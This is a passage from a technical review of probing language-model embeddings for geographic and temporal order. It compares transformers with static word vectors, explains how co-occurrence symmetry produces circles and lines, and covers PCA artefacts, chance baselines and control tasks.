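Language models learn their number lines, circles and maps from text, and the pattern of which words occur together may already contain that order. Writers tend to mention neighbouring towns in the same paragraph, and biographies of fifteenth-century painters share words that rarely appear in biographies of film stars. A model that only tracked such associations would give similar embeddings to neighbouring towns and to people of the same period. Some researchers think probes for place and time mostly pick up these similarities. If so, an accurate probe doesn't show that the model has built a map or a timeline.

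Static embeddings, such as those from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, make this view testable because they are little more than summaries of word co-occurrence. A probe is applied directly to each name's vector, so whatever it recovers was available without a network processing the name.

### Maps from newspapers and word vectors

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together". They counted which words appeared in which paragraphs of three newspapers, compressed the counts to 300 numbers per word, and measured how similar the vectors were for 50 large US cities. They placed the cities in a plane so that cities with similar vectors lay close together. The correlation between these positions and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for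 the *New York Times*.

*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the newspaper data could not be used to distinguish latitude from longitude, or the true map from one with north and south reversed. Similarities between pairs of cities determine a map only up to rotation and reflection. A linear probe avoids this problem because its training labels specify which direction is north.

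The method also works for fictional places. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) found that the co-occurrence of place names in Tolkien's novels predicts where the places lie in Middle Earth.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared Word2Vec with five early language models on 3,527 cities. They scored each model by how far, as a fraction, its probe's average error fell below that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction was 0.50 for Word2Vec, 0.56 for the larger of two BERT models, and between 0.36 and 0.47 for the others. With a small nonlinear probe, Word2Vec did best, at 0.67. All the models were imprecise, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, so the results left open whether a much larger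 model would clearly outperform static embeddings.

### The same names and probes

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's study with static embeddings in place of Llama-2. Barenholtz used the same names from the datasets of world places and historical figures, the same split into training and test items, and the same ridge regression, and represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. For coordinates, R² was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText. For year of death, it was 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, respectively. Static embeddings therefore account for about half the variance, well below Llama-2's R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

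Barenholtz ran two language models on the same names to find out what the extra accuracy consists of. In the table, "order within" is the correlation between predictions and true values after subtracting the mean of each country or century from both.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Order within countries | R², year of death | Order within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
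| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, input table, averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer, 300 components | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.11 |

Most of the language models' advantage over static embeddings must come from the layers after the input embeddings, because averaging Llama's input embeddings over a name gives about the same scores as static embeddings. Embedding length explains little of the advantage, since reducing Llama's embeddings to their 300 largest principal components, the length of the static vectors, barely lowered R².

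Barenholtz argues that this gain is mostly coarse sorting. About 96% of the variance in latitude lies between countries, and 99.6% of the variance in year of death lies between centuries. Predicting each place's latitude as its country's average would therefore give an R² of 0.96. Within countries and centuries, every representation orders items poorly. People of the same century share events and vocabulary, so richer word associations could improve the coarse sorting without any timeline. On this argument, a real map or timeline should be detectable in the order within countries and centuries, where the language models gain least.

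For dates, this argument is weaker than it looks, because a real but noisy timeline would also fail within centuries. Suppose that a least-squares probe reads one continuous timeline and that its errors are independent of the true date. If a fraction w of the variance lies within groups, the expected correlation within groups is

r = √[R²w / (R²w + 1 − R²)].

With w = 0.004, the formula gives 0.12 for Llama, 0.10 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe, almost exactly the measured values. Llama's median error is 95 years, so it can't order people from the same century, whether or not the model has a timeline. For latitude, w is 0.04 and the formula gives 0.48 for Llama and 0.19 for GloVe, well above the measured 0.35 and 0.06. Places therefore seem to cluster by country more than they would on a single noisy map.

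An ordinary probe understates the geographic order within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything from Llama's embeddings that the country could linearly predict, and fitted a new probe to the remainder, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Fitting the first probe gave little weight to this finer order, because almost all the error it could reduce came from differences between countries. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what static vectors could predict. Most of Llama's order within countries therefore can't be linearly predicted from static vectors.

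The two kinds of embedding share mainly information about country and century. When Barenholtz removed the part of Llama's full embeddings that static vectors could predict, R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, although that part held at most a third of the variance. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

The words closest to a place name suggest what information a probe on static vectors uses. In GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". None of these words refers to a longitude, but individual words correlate with coordinates at up to 0.45.

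### Vectors for identified places and people

An average of word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. To separate such cases, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns this vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors cover 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. The covered items are easier for every method, so the scores below are slightly higher than those above.

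| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

For year of death, the article vectors predict better than Pythia and match Llama-2-7B to within the margin of error. This is the best evidence that word statistics already supply the order, because no network processed the names in context to produce the article vectors. For coordinates, the article vectors match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large. R² is based on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions can lower Pythia's R² even though it is more accurate for the typical place.

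Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the correct entity, whereas a language model has to infer the entity from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. The results show that associations can be enough to reach these scores, but not that a language model relies on associations alone.

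### Whole continents and periods left out

Barenholtz left out whole continents, one at a time, as Gurnee and Tegmark had done with countries, and found that the continents couldn't be placed from any representation. R² was negative for every representation, and with Llama it was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, Llama's median error in longitude was 153 degrees, nearly halfway around the world. A linear probe could also fail this way if the model stored longitude as a circle, as Feuerstein and colleagues suspect, so the result doesn't rule out a map of another shape.

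For dates, Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods with equal numbers of people. Overall R² was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the article vectors. When one of the three middle periods was left out of training, Llama's median error was between 97 and 133 years, close to its 101 years with random test items. When the last period, people who died after 1815, was left out, it was 337 years. Nobody in the data died after 2021, so if the errors came from dating people too early, as seems likely, the probe placed at least half of this group before 1700. Like the axes for daily news, the probe did not extend reliably to later dates.

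Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. Static embeddings differ from a transformer in training text, objective and architecture, so comparing them can't show which difference produces the transformer's advantage. The comparison also includes no model larger than Llama-2-7B and does not address Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on neurons. The practical proposal is that researchers report every decoding result next to the score of static embeddings on the same items. Feuerstein and colleagues list no static embeddings among their models, so it is unclear how much of their ordering of speeches and news required more than an average of the word embeddings.

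### Why co-occurrence makes lines and circles

Showing that static embeddings contain an order does not explain how it gets there. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive it from a simple property of text. Let Pᵢ be how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j occur near each other, both as probabilities. Their measure of association is

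Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)] ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

The matrix entry Mᵢⱼ is positive when words i and j occur together more often than chance would predict. Word2Vec-style training gives each word i a vector wᵢ such that wᵢ·wⱼ approximately equals Mᵢⱼ. The match is exact if the vectors have enough coordinates and M has no negative eigenvalues.

Now suppose that the association between two years depends only on how far apart they are. The years 1914 and 1918 then have the same association as 1964 and 1968, and

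Mᵢⱼ = C(|xᵢ − xⱼ|)

for some function C of the distance between positions xᵢ and xⱼ. Shifting every year by the same amount leaves M unchanged, a property called translation symmetry.

PCA needs only the products wᵢ·wⱼ, so it can be carried out on M directly. After centring, the items' positions on each component are an eigenvector of M times the square root of its eigenvalue. For a cyclic variable such as the month, these eigenvectors are waves. If a runs over the steps around the cycle, then

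Σⱼ C(|xᵢ − xⱼ|) cos(kxⱼ) = λₖ cos(kxᵢ), where λₖ = Σₐ C(|a|) cos(ka).

So multiplying M by a cosine wave returns the same wave, scaled by λₖ. The sine terms cancel because C is the same in both directions. A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so the two waves have equal variance. If association falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. PC1 and PC2 are then a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year, which puts the months on a circle.

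Historical years don't wrap around, and having two ends changes the shape of the waves. Karkada and colleagues solve the case C = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|/σ), where positions run from −1 to 1 and σ sets how far associations reach. PC1 is proportional to sin(k₁x), where k₁ lies between π/2 and π and satisfies tan k₁ = −σk₁. PC2 is a cosine minus its mean, which makes an arch. For σ = 1, k₁ is 2.03, and PC1 rises along the middle 77% of the range and turns back slightly at both ends. For σ = 0.1, it rises along only 55%. PC1's rank correlation with year therefore depends on how far associations reach, even though the word statistics follow the same rule in every period.

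A linear probe can recover a straight line by adding waves together, just as a Fourier series builds one from sines. Karkada and colleagues analyze evenly spaced items on a cycle or a grid without edges. They prove that the squared error of the best probe on the r largest components shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a map. This would explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could recover dates from a modest number of components.

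### Five years worked through

Five successive years are enough to see all of this. Let the association be 1 between a year and itself and halve with every year of distance, which is an exponential C. The matrix M is then

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Year 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Year 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
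| Year 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Year 5 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Centring M and finding its eigenvectors gives these positions on the first three components:

| Year | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −0.48 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Share of variance | 44% | 26% | 16% |

PC1 has the years in perfect order (ρ = 1), although M says only which years go together and never which comes first. The gaps at the ends are 0.14 and those in the middle 0.48, because the sine wave flattens out. PC2 is the arch. A probe that uses only PC1 has an R² of 0.96 on these five years, and adding PC3 makes it exact:

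year = 3 + 2.79 × PC1 − 0.93 × PC3.

If the five items formed a cycle instead, so that the first and fifth were neighbours, PC1 and PC2 would each explain 36% of the variance and the items would lie at the corners of a regular pentagon.

### Real text and a peak in the probe's error

Karkada and colleagues measured M for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia. Associations between months, and between years, depended mainly on distance, and an exponential curve fitted them well. Static embeddings trained on this text had the predicted circle for months and open curve for years. "May", which is also a verb, deviated from the circle, so they left it out when computing the components. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length.

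The same shapes appeared inside Gemma 2 2B, a language model, along with other patterns. Gemma splits years into digits, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar embeddings. For US states, the largest component separated two-token names from the rest, and the researchers skipped it before comparing the other components with their theory. The theory accounts for some of Gemma's largest components, but not for the effects of how a name is written. The real M also has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so the theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

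They also fitted linear probes to static embeddings of the years from 1900 to 2020, using 60 years for training and 60 for testing. As they added components to the probe, its test error fell, rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. With 60 components, there is generally only one set of weights that fits all 60 training years exactly, and it may put large weights on tiny, noisy components. With more components, many exact fits exist, and the regression uses the one with the smallest weights. A well-chosen ridge penalty removed the peak. Without such a penalty, a probe with as many components as training items can score badly even on embeddings that contain a clear order.

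### The circle without the months' co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes from writers mentioning neighbouring months together. They describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually set the 144 entries of M for pairs of months to zero, the value for unrelated words, and kept everything else. With 1,000 coordinates per word, the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order, and their products closely matched the deleted associations.

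Their explanation is that the time of year affects many words besides the months. "Ski" is more common in winter contexts and "beach" in summer ones. Suppose that each such word i has a favourite time tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is largest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, then averaging over the year gives

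Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K depends only on the difference between the two words' favourite times. In this model, translation symmetry is a consequence, not an assumption. The eigenvalues of the main seasonal waves also grow with the number of seasonal words, while the number of deleted entries stays at 144, so the deletion hardly affects them. The number of coordinates matters too. With as many coordinates as words, the products would simply have reproduced the zeros, whereas 1,000 coordinates have room only for the strongest patterns across the whole vocabulary.

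The researchers restored the circle by embedding only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, but the circle did not return when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words.

### Whether an inherited order counts

Even if text statistics account for much of the order, the layers of a language model add to it. For example, the word "May" on its own lies off the circle of months in every layer of Gemma. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moves towards its place on the circle as it passes through the layers, which a static vector can't do. Some orders also can't come from co-occurrence at all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a direction for how recently a model had trained on meaningless aliases, an order that no text contained.

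A language model can use an order even if that order came from word statistics. For example, a circular arrangement of the months is useful for working out which month comes five months after November. Static embeddings can't show whether a language model uses its circle this way, because they are fixed vectors and don't compute answers.

The hardest disagreement is over what counts as a representation of time. Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted "superficial statistics" with a model of the world, and Barenholtz treats static embeddings as an example of superficial statistics. But the experiment with the months makes this contrast less clear. The altered statistics didn't directly link any month to another, yet compressing the associations of thousands of words recovered the calendar, because the calendar had shaped those associations. One could say that static embeddings have no model of the world,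 so the probe's success means little, or that they have learned a crude one.

Finer order alone won't distinguish between these readings. Static vectors built from Wikipedia place single years along a smooth curve, so word associations can supply finer order than country or century when people often write about the items together. A better test would change a position while keeping the words nearly the same, for example with two prompts that place an invented town 50 or 500 kilometres north of Madrid. The average of the static vectors would barely differ between the prompts, so if the location estimated by a probe fitted to real cities shifted by about the right distance, the model's layers must have computed the town's position.

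## Whether a high score can arise without a coded order

Static word vectors show that a language model can inherit an order from its training text. More basically, a high score may come from the analysis itself. PCA tends to lay out any smooth sequence of points in order, and a linear probe with more weights than items can match any labels. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the score to expect from points that do not lie along a line.

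### Random walks that look like number lines

In a random walk, each point equals the previous one plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to such a walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Researchers had been using the first two principal components to plot how a network's weights change during training, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wanted to know how much of the pattern would appear in a purely random process.

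In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random steps are almost always nearly perpendicular. If every step has length 1, Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared distance between points s and t:

|xₛ − xₜ|² = |s − t|.

PCA depends only on these distances, and they are practically the same for every such walk. For n points, the position of point t on component k is proportional to

cos(πk(t − ½)/n),

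and for a long walk the component's share of the variance is proportional to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, that share is

6/(π²k²).

For a random walk, PC1 explains 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%, and the first 12 components explain 95%. The walk's projection onto PC1 is half a cosine wave. It moves in one direction from the first point to the last, so its rank correlation with time is 1. Its Pearson correlation with time is 0.993. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with the theory. The result holds for any step distribution with a mean of zero and a finite covariance, as long as the steps spread over many more directions than there are steps.

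The walk would count as a number line by the usual measures, but no direction in it corresponds to "later". The step from the second point to the third is perpendicular to the step from the seventh to the eighth, whereas on a number line they would be parallel. PC1 runs roughly from the beginning of the walk to the end because those points are furthest apart, and the others fall in between.

Whether a random walk looks ordered under PCA depends on its number of dimensions. In the plots of *the purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the website LessWrong, a five-dimensional walk looks random on its first two components, while a 500-dimensional one follows a smooth curve from left to right. The essay warns about plots that follow an embedding from layer to layer. Each layer of a transformer adds to the previous vector, so random additions would produce a random walk. People have interpreted such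 plots as showing one behaviour that grows with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers, but PC1 and PC2 of a random walk show the same pattern.

A turn in such a curve may still be real, but it needs support from another measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to the outputs of transformers at successive points in training. It treated the turning points as meaningful only because the networks' errors on unfamiliar kinds of input followed the same trend.

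### Phantom oscillations and horseshoes

Random walks are one case of a more general effect. PCA produces waves whenever neighbouring items have similar vectors and the similarity depends mainly on how far apart the items are. Shinn (2023) called these waves phantom oscillations. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that the waves appear in recordings of brain activity that change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the recordings oscillates. The circles and curves that co-occurrence theory predicts for months and years come from the same mathematics.

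Random walks and unrelated points are two ends of one family, which Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analyzed:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + random step.

At α = 0 this is a random walk, and at α = 1 each point is independent of the one before. The five years whose association halved with each year of distance correspond to α = ½. PC1 explained 44% of their variance, compared with 65% for a five-point random walk and 25% for five unrelated points.

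Small shifts can have a similar effect. Suppose that every coordinate of an embedding responds most strongly to numbers near 5, along the same bell-shaped curve f, but that the peaks lie at slightly different distances δ from 5. Then each coordinate is approximately

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δf′(t) + ½δ²f″(t).

Each coordinate is roughly f plus a different multiple of its slope f′. If the numbers and the peaks are both spread evenly around 5, one principal component follows f and another follows f′. Because f′ changes steadily across the middle of the bell, the component that follows it puts the numbers there in perfect order, even though no coordinate rises steadily with the number.

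The waves also explain why ordered items often form an arch. For any angle θ, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so a point's position on PC2 of a random walk is a quadratic function of its position on PC1, and the plot is a parabola. An arch is therefore poor evidence that a model has a second feature, such as one for how extreme a number is. *Distance Correlation Methods for Discovering Associations in Large Astrophysical Databases* (2013) reports that archaeologists and ecologists call this pattern the horseshoe effect. In correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA for tables of counts, it is called the Guttman effect.

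### When smoothness is itself a finding

A defender of number lines can reply that smoothness also needs an explanation. Successive moments of a brain recording resemble each other because activity takes time to change, but the tokens "7" and "8" have no such connection. A language model's input embeddings normally start as random vectors, so if the digits later form a smooth sequence, training has made neighbours similar. Karkada and colleagues trace the smooth curve of years to a regularity in how writers use years, so the curve reflects a property of text rather than a flaw in PCA.

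If each item is most similar to its neighbours in the order, the embeddings contain enough information to reconstruct the order, except for which end comes first. Archaeologists use the same principle to order graves by date from the kinds of objects they share. But similarity between neighbours does not imply that there is a single direction in the embedding space along which all the items appear in order.

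Comparing steps from different parts of the order can show whether they share a direction. The cosine between the steps from 2 to 3 and from 7 to 8 is 1 on a straight, rising number line and about 0 in a random walk. With many items, even a small average cosine can put most of the variance along the shared direction. Suppose each step combines a fixed part of length m with a random part of length s. The fixed part then contributes nm²/(2s²) times as much variance as the random part, where n is the number of items. With 100 items and m = s/3, the average cosine is only 0.1, but about 85% of the variance lies along the shared direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variances of real training runs, including one of the image network ResNet-50, resembled those of a random walk with this kind of drift.

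In a random walk, an axis between two points doesn't order anything beyond them, because every later point has the same projection. This is consistent with the failure of the daily-news axes outside their own period. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues' axis for training order, when built from the last two groups, still ordered the first four, which would all have had the same projection in a random walk.

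Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, argue that their components are not phantom oscillations. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a spiral in numerical order. Phantom oscillations have one frequency per component, and the slower waves explain more of the variance. The spiral also separated even numbers from odd ones, which doesn't fit that pattern. In a random walk of 118 points, one for each proton number, the fastest wave, which alternates between neighbours, would explain only 0.01% of the variance.

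The even–odd split is convincing evidence of something beyond smoothness, but it does not explain the order along PC1. Binding energy changes gradually with the number of protons, so a network that predicts it will tend to give neighbouring numbers similar embeddings, and PCA would then put them in order. Kitouni and colleagues also found that the network kept most of its accuracy when they set all but the first few components to zero. This result is weaker evidence than it seems because keeping the top components, which hold most of the variance by definition, changes the embeddings little whether or not the waves are phantoms.

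Agreement between several measures has the same limitation if they all use the same distances. *Context Is King* (2026) scored how closely the distances between embeddings matched those expected for a ring in eight language models. Across the models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how clean the ring looked under PCA, and 0.83 with the models' accuracy on questions about which items were neighbours. The paper concludes from these and two other comparisons that the ring is not an artefact of high dimensions. The accuracy result supports this best because it comes from the models' output. The match with PCA is less informative, since an artefact of smoothness would affect both measures.

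### Chance levels for ten digits and twelve months

Small samples can also raise PC1's share of the variance, even without smoothness. Suppose that N items have unrelated embeddings of equal length with many coordinates. The points are then about equally far apart, so each of the N − 1 components holds about 1/(N − 1) of the variance, which is 25% for five items and 11% for ten. PC1's share will be somewhat higher because PCA sorts the components by variance, and higher still in real embeddings, which vary more in some directions than in others.

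If the order along a component is random, the rank correlation ρ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

1/√(N − 1).

When items are in random order, their rank correlation with the true order averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n items. The standard deviation is 0.50 for five items, 0.33 for ten and 0.10 for 101. Five items in random order have a 1 in 60 chance of being perfectly sorted, either ascending or descending.

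These levels help in judging the test that Singh ran on Qwen2.5-1.5B after the experiments with small transformers. Singh passed the digits, the months and a set of size adjectives through the model one at a time, then correlated their positions on the principal components with their ranks. The paper gives no chance levels. The last four rows below assume unrelated points.

| | Digits | Months |
|---|---|---|
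| Number of items | 10 | 12 |
| Reported correlation with rank | 0.81, on PC2 | 0.41 |
| Standard deviation by chance | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Two-sided p for one component chosen in advance | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| Average size of the best of three correlations by chance | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Probability that the best of three is at least as high | About 0.01 | About 0.5 |

For the months, the correlation is unremarkable even if Singh chose the component in advance. Singh also reports the best of the top three components for each layer. With twelve unrelated items, the best of three would average 0.41, which is the value Singh reports.

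A correlation of 0.41 is too close to chance to indicate any particular arrangement of the months. Singh interprets it as a sign that they form a cycle, which a line can't represent. If the months lay evenly around a circle on PC1 and PC2, the better of those components would have a correlation with the month's number between 0.56 and 0.79. If 0.41 is the best result among the three components, it is too low for such a circle. If it refers to a single component, a circle could produce it, but so could twelve unrelated points.

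The result for digits is harder to explain by chance. Even allowing for the choice among three components and the three sets of items, the probability of such a high correlation by chance is at most 0.04. However, the correlation could still arise without a number line. Small digits are more common in text than large ones, so a component that followed frequency would also put 1 to 9 roughly in order.

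Singh found that the correlations were roughly the same throughout the model and concluded that the order is stable. But the residual stream carries each input vector forward, so an accidental order in the input table could also persist through many layers. Agreement between layers therefore adds little evidence of a coded order. For the same reason, choosing the best of 28 layers inflates a score less than choosing the best of 28 independent tests.

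With a permutation test, the researcher doesn't have to work out how closely the layers are related. The researcher shuffles the ranks among the items, repeats the whole search over components and layers, and records the best correlation. After thousands of shuffles, p is the proportion of these best scores that equal or exceed the real one. The whole search has to be repeated for each shuffle because shuffling only after choosing the best component and layer would give a p-value that is too small.

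PCA doesn't use the items' ranks, so shuffling them can't test a variance fraction. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of a simulated neural circuit, instead compared each component's variance fraction with those from 10,000 permutations of the data. For embeddings, one could shuffle each coordinate separately among the items. This tests whether the coordinates vary together but not whether they encode order, and embeddings generated by a random walk would pass easily.

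### Why a probe can fit any labels

A linear probe with at least N − 1 coordinates can fit N items perfectly, whatever their labels. To see this, subtract the first item's embedding from each of the others. Unless one of these N − 1 difference vectors is a combination of the rest, the equations

w·(xᵢ − x₁) = yᵢ − y₁

have a solution w for any labels, and setting b = y₁ − w·x₁ completes the probe. Qwen2.5-1.5B's embeddings have 1,536 coordinates, so a probe can assign the ten digits their true values, their values in shuffled order or ten random telephone numbers, always with an R² of 1.

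A linear probe can partly fit random labels even when there are more items than coordinates. With N items, d coordinates and random labels, an unpenalised probe has an expected R² of d/(N − 1) on the items it was fitted to. For the 37,539 historical figures and the 4,096 coordinates of the smallest Llama-2 model, this is 11%.

The angles between probe directions can also mislead. Singh found that the directions for digits, months and sizes were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.2, and concluded that each domain has its own axis. But unrelated directions in 1,536 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Probes fitted to shuffled labels might produce similar angles, so the comparison needs them as a control.

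Leave-one-out scoring catches this kind of overfitting. With ten unrelated points, R² falls to −0.23, the score of a probe that has learned nothing. But a random walk can still score high. Suppose the fifth of ten points is left out and the probe uses the smallest weights that fit the rest. The two steps from the fourth point to the sixth must together add 2 to the output. The smallest weights divide this equally between the steps, so the prediction for the fifth point is exactly 5. When each point is left out in turn, only the predictions for the two end points are wrong, by 1 each, and R² is 0.98.

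The following table compares ten unrelated points, a ten-point random walk and ten points on a straight line, all in a high-dimensional space.

| | Unrelated points | Random walk | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on PC1 | 11% | 62% | 100% |
| Size of ρ on PC1 | About 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| R² on the fitted items | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out R² | −0.23 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Cosine between separate steps | 0 | 0 | 1 |
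| Predictions for 8, 9 and 10 after fitting 1 to 7 | 4, 4, 4 | 7, 7, 7 | 8, 9, 10 |

Only the last two rows clearly distinguish the random walk from the line. The range left out has to be at one end, because the probe interpolates across a gap in the middle and predicts every missing point correctly, as it may have done for Gurnee and Tegmark's missing centuries.

A probe can also succeed on held-out items by learning the order from its training labels. Suppose the embedding of a three-digit number is the sum of three random vectors, one for each digit in its place. The vectors for 6 and 7 in the hundreds place are unrelated, so the embeddings don't encode that 7 is larger than 6. But a probe can learn to add 600 for the first vector and 700 for the second, and do the same for tens and units. It will then predict numbers it has never seen with an R² of 1. If the researcher leaves out all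 the numbers from 700 to 799, the probe can't learn a value for 7 in the hundreds place. It uses the average of the other eight hundreds digits, 4.75, and so predicts about 525 for 750.

One good check is to run the probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe also succeeds on a network with random weights, the information must come from how the input is represented or from the network's architecture. For example, Sonthalia and colleagues' untrained image networks partly ranked images by one of the head angles.

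### Control tasks and restricted shuffles

A trained network may still make it easy for a probe to recognise individual items and memorise their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that has random answers. They fitted probes to predict each word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

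| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is barely better than the linear probe on the real task and can memorise almost everything, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo arranges parts of speech. The linear probe also memorises a lot. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from words being easier to identify there.

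For ordinal variables, the usefulness of a control task depends on how the researcher divides the data. A probe can predict a word's random label in the test data only if the word also occurs in the training data. Suppose that each number from 1 to 100 appears in 50 sentences. If the researcher divides the data by sentence, every number occurs in both sets, and a probe could learn a random rank for each one, which a control task would reveal. If the researcher divides the data by number, no probe can predict the random ranks of unseen numbers, so the control task adds no information beyond the held-out score.

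In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction behind control tasks. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing an embedding reduces uncertainty about a label. Under that definition, a probe that learns the task has found the information, and researchers should use the most accurate probe they can.

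The amount of information that embeddings contain about rank can't show whether they are arranged in order. If ten equally likely digits have distinct embeddings, each embedding identifies its digit and so provides log₂10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the digit's rank, whether the ranks follow the real order or a random one. Comparing how well a restricted probe predicts real and random ranks does test whether the embeddings are arranged along a number line.

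Pimentel and colleagues suggest a different baseline, which they call a control function. It replaces each embedding R with a simpler representation c(R), such as a static vector for the same word, and measures the gain

I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

where T is the label and I is mutual information. For parts of speech, their estimates for BERT, another early language model, exceeded the control in only five of eleven languages. Barenholtz's comparison of Llama-2 with static embeddings follows the same reasoning, with R² in place of mutual information.

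Another option is to shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with embeddings taken from a language model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying such an embedding into another run of the model will lead to the right answer. Embeddings from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The study therefore shuffled the labels among embeddings from the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, all 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

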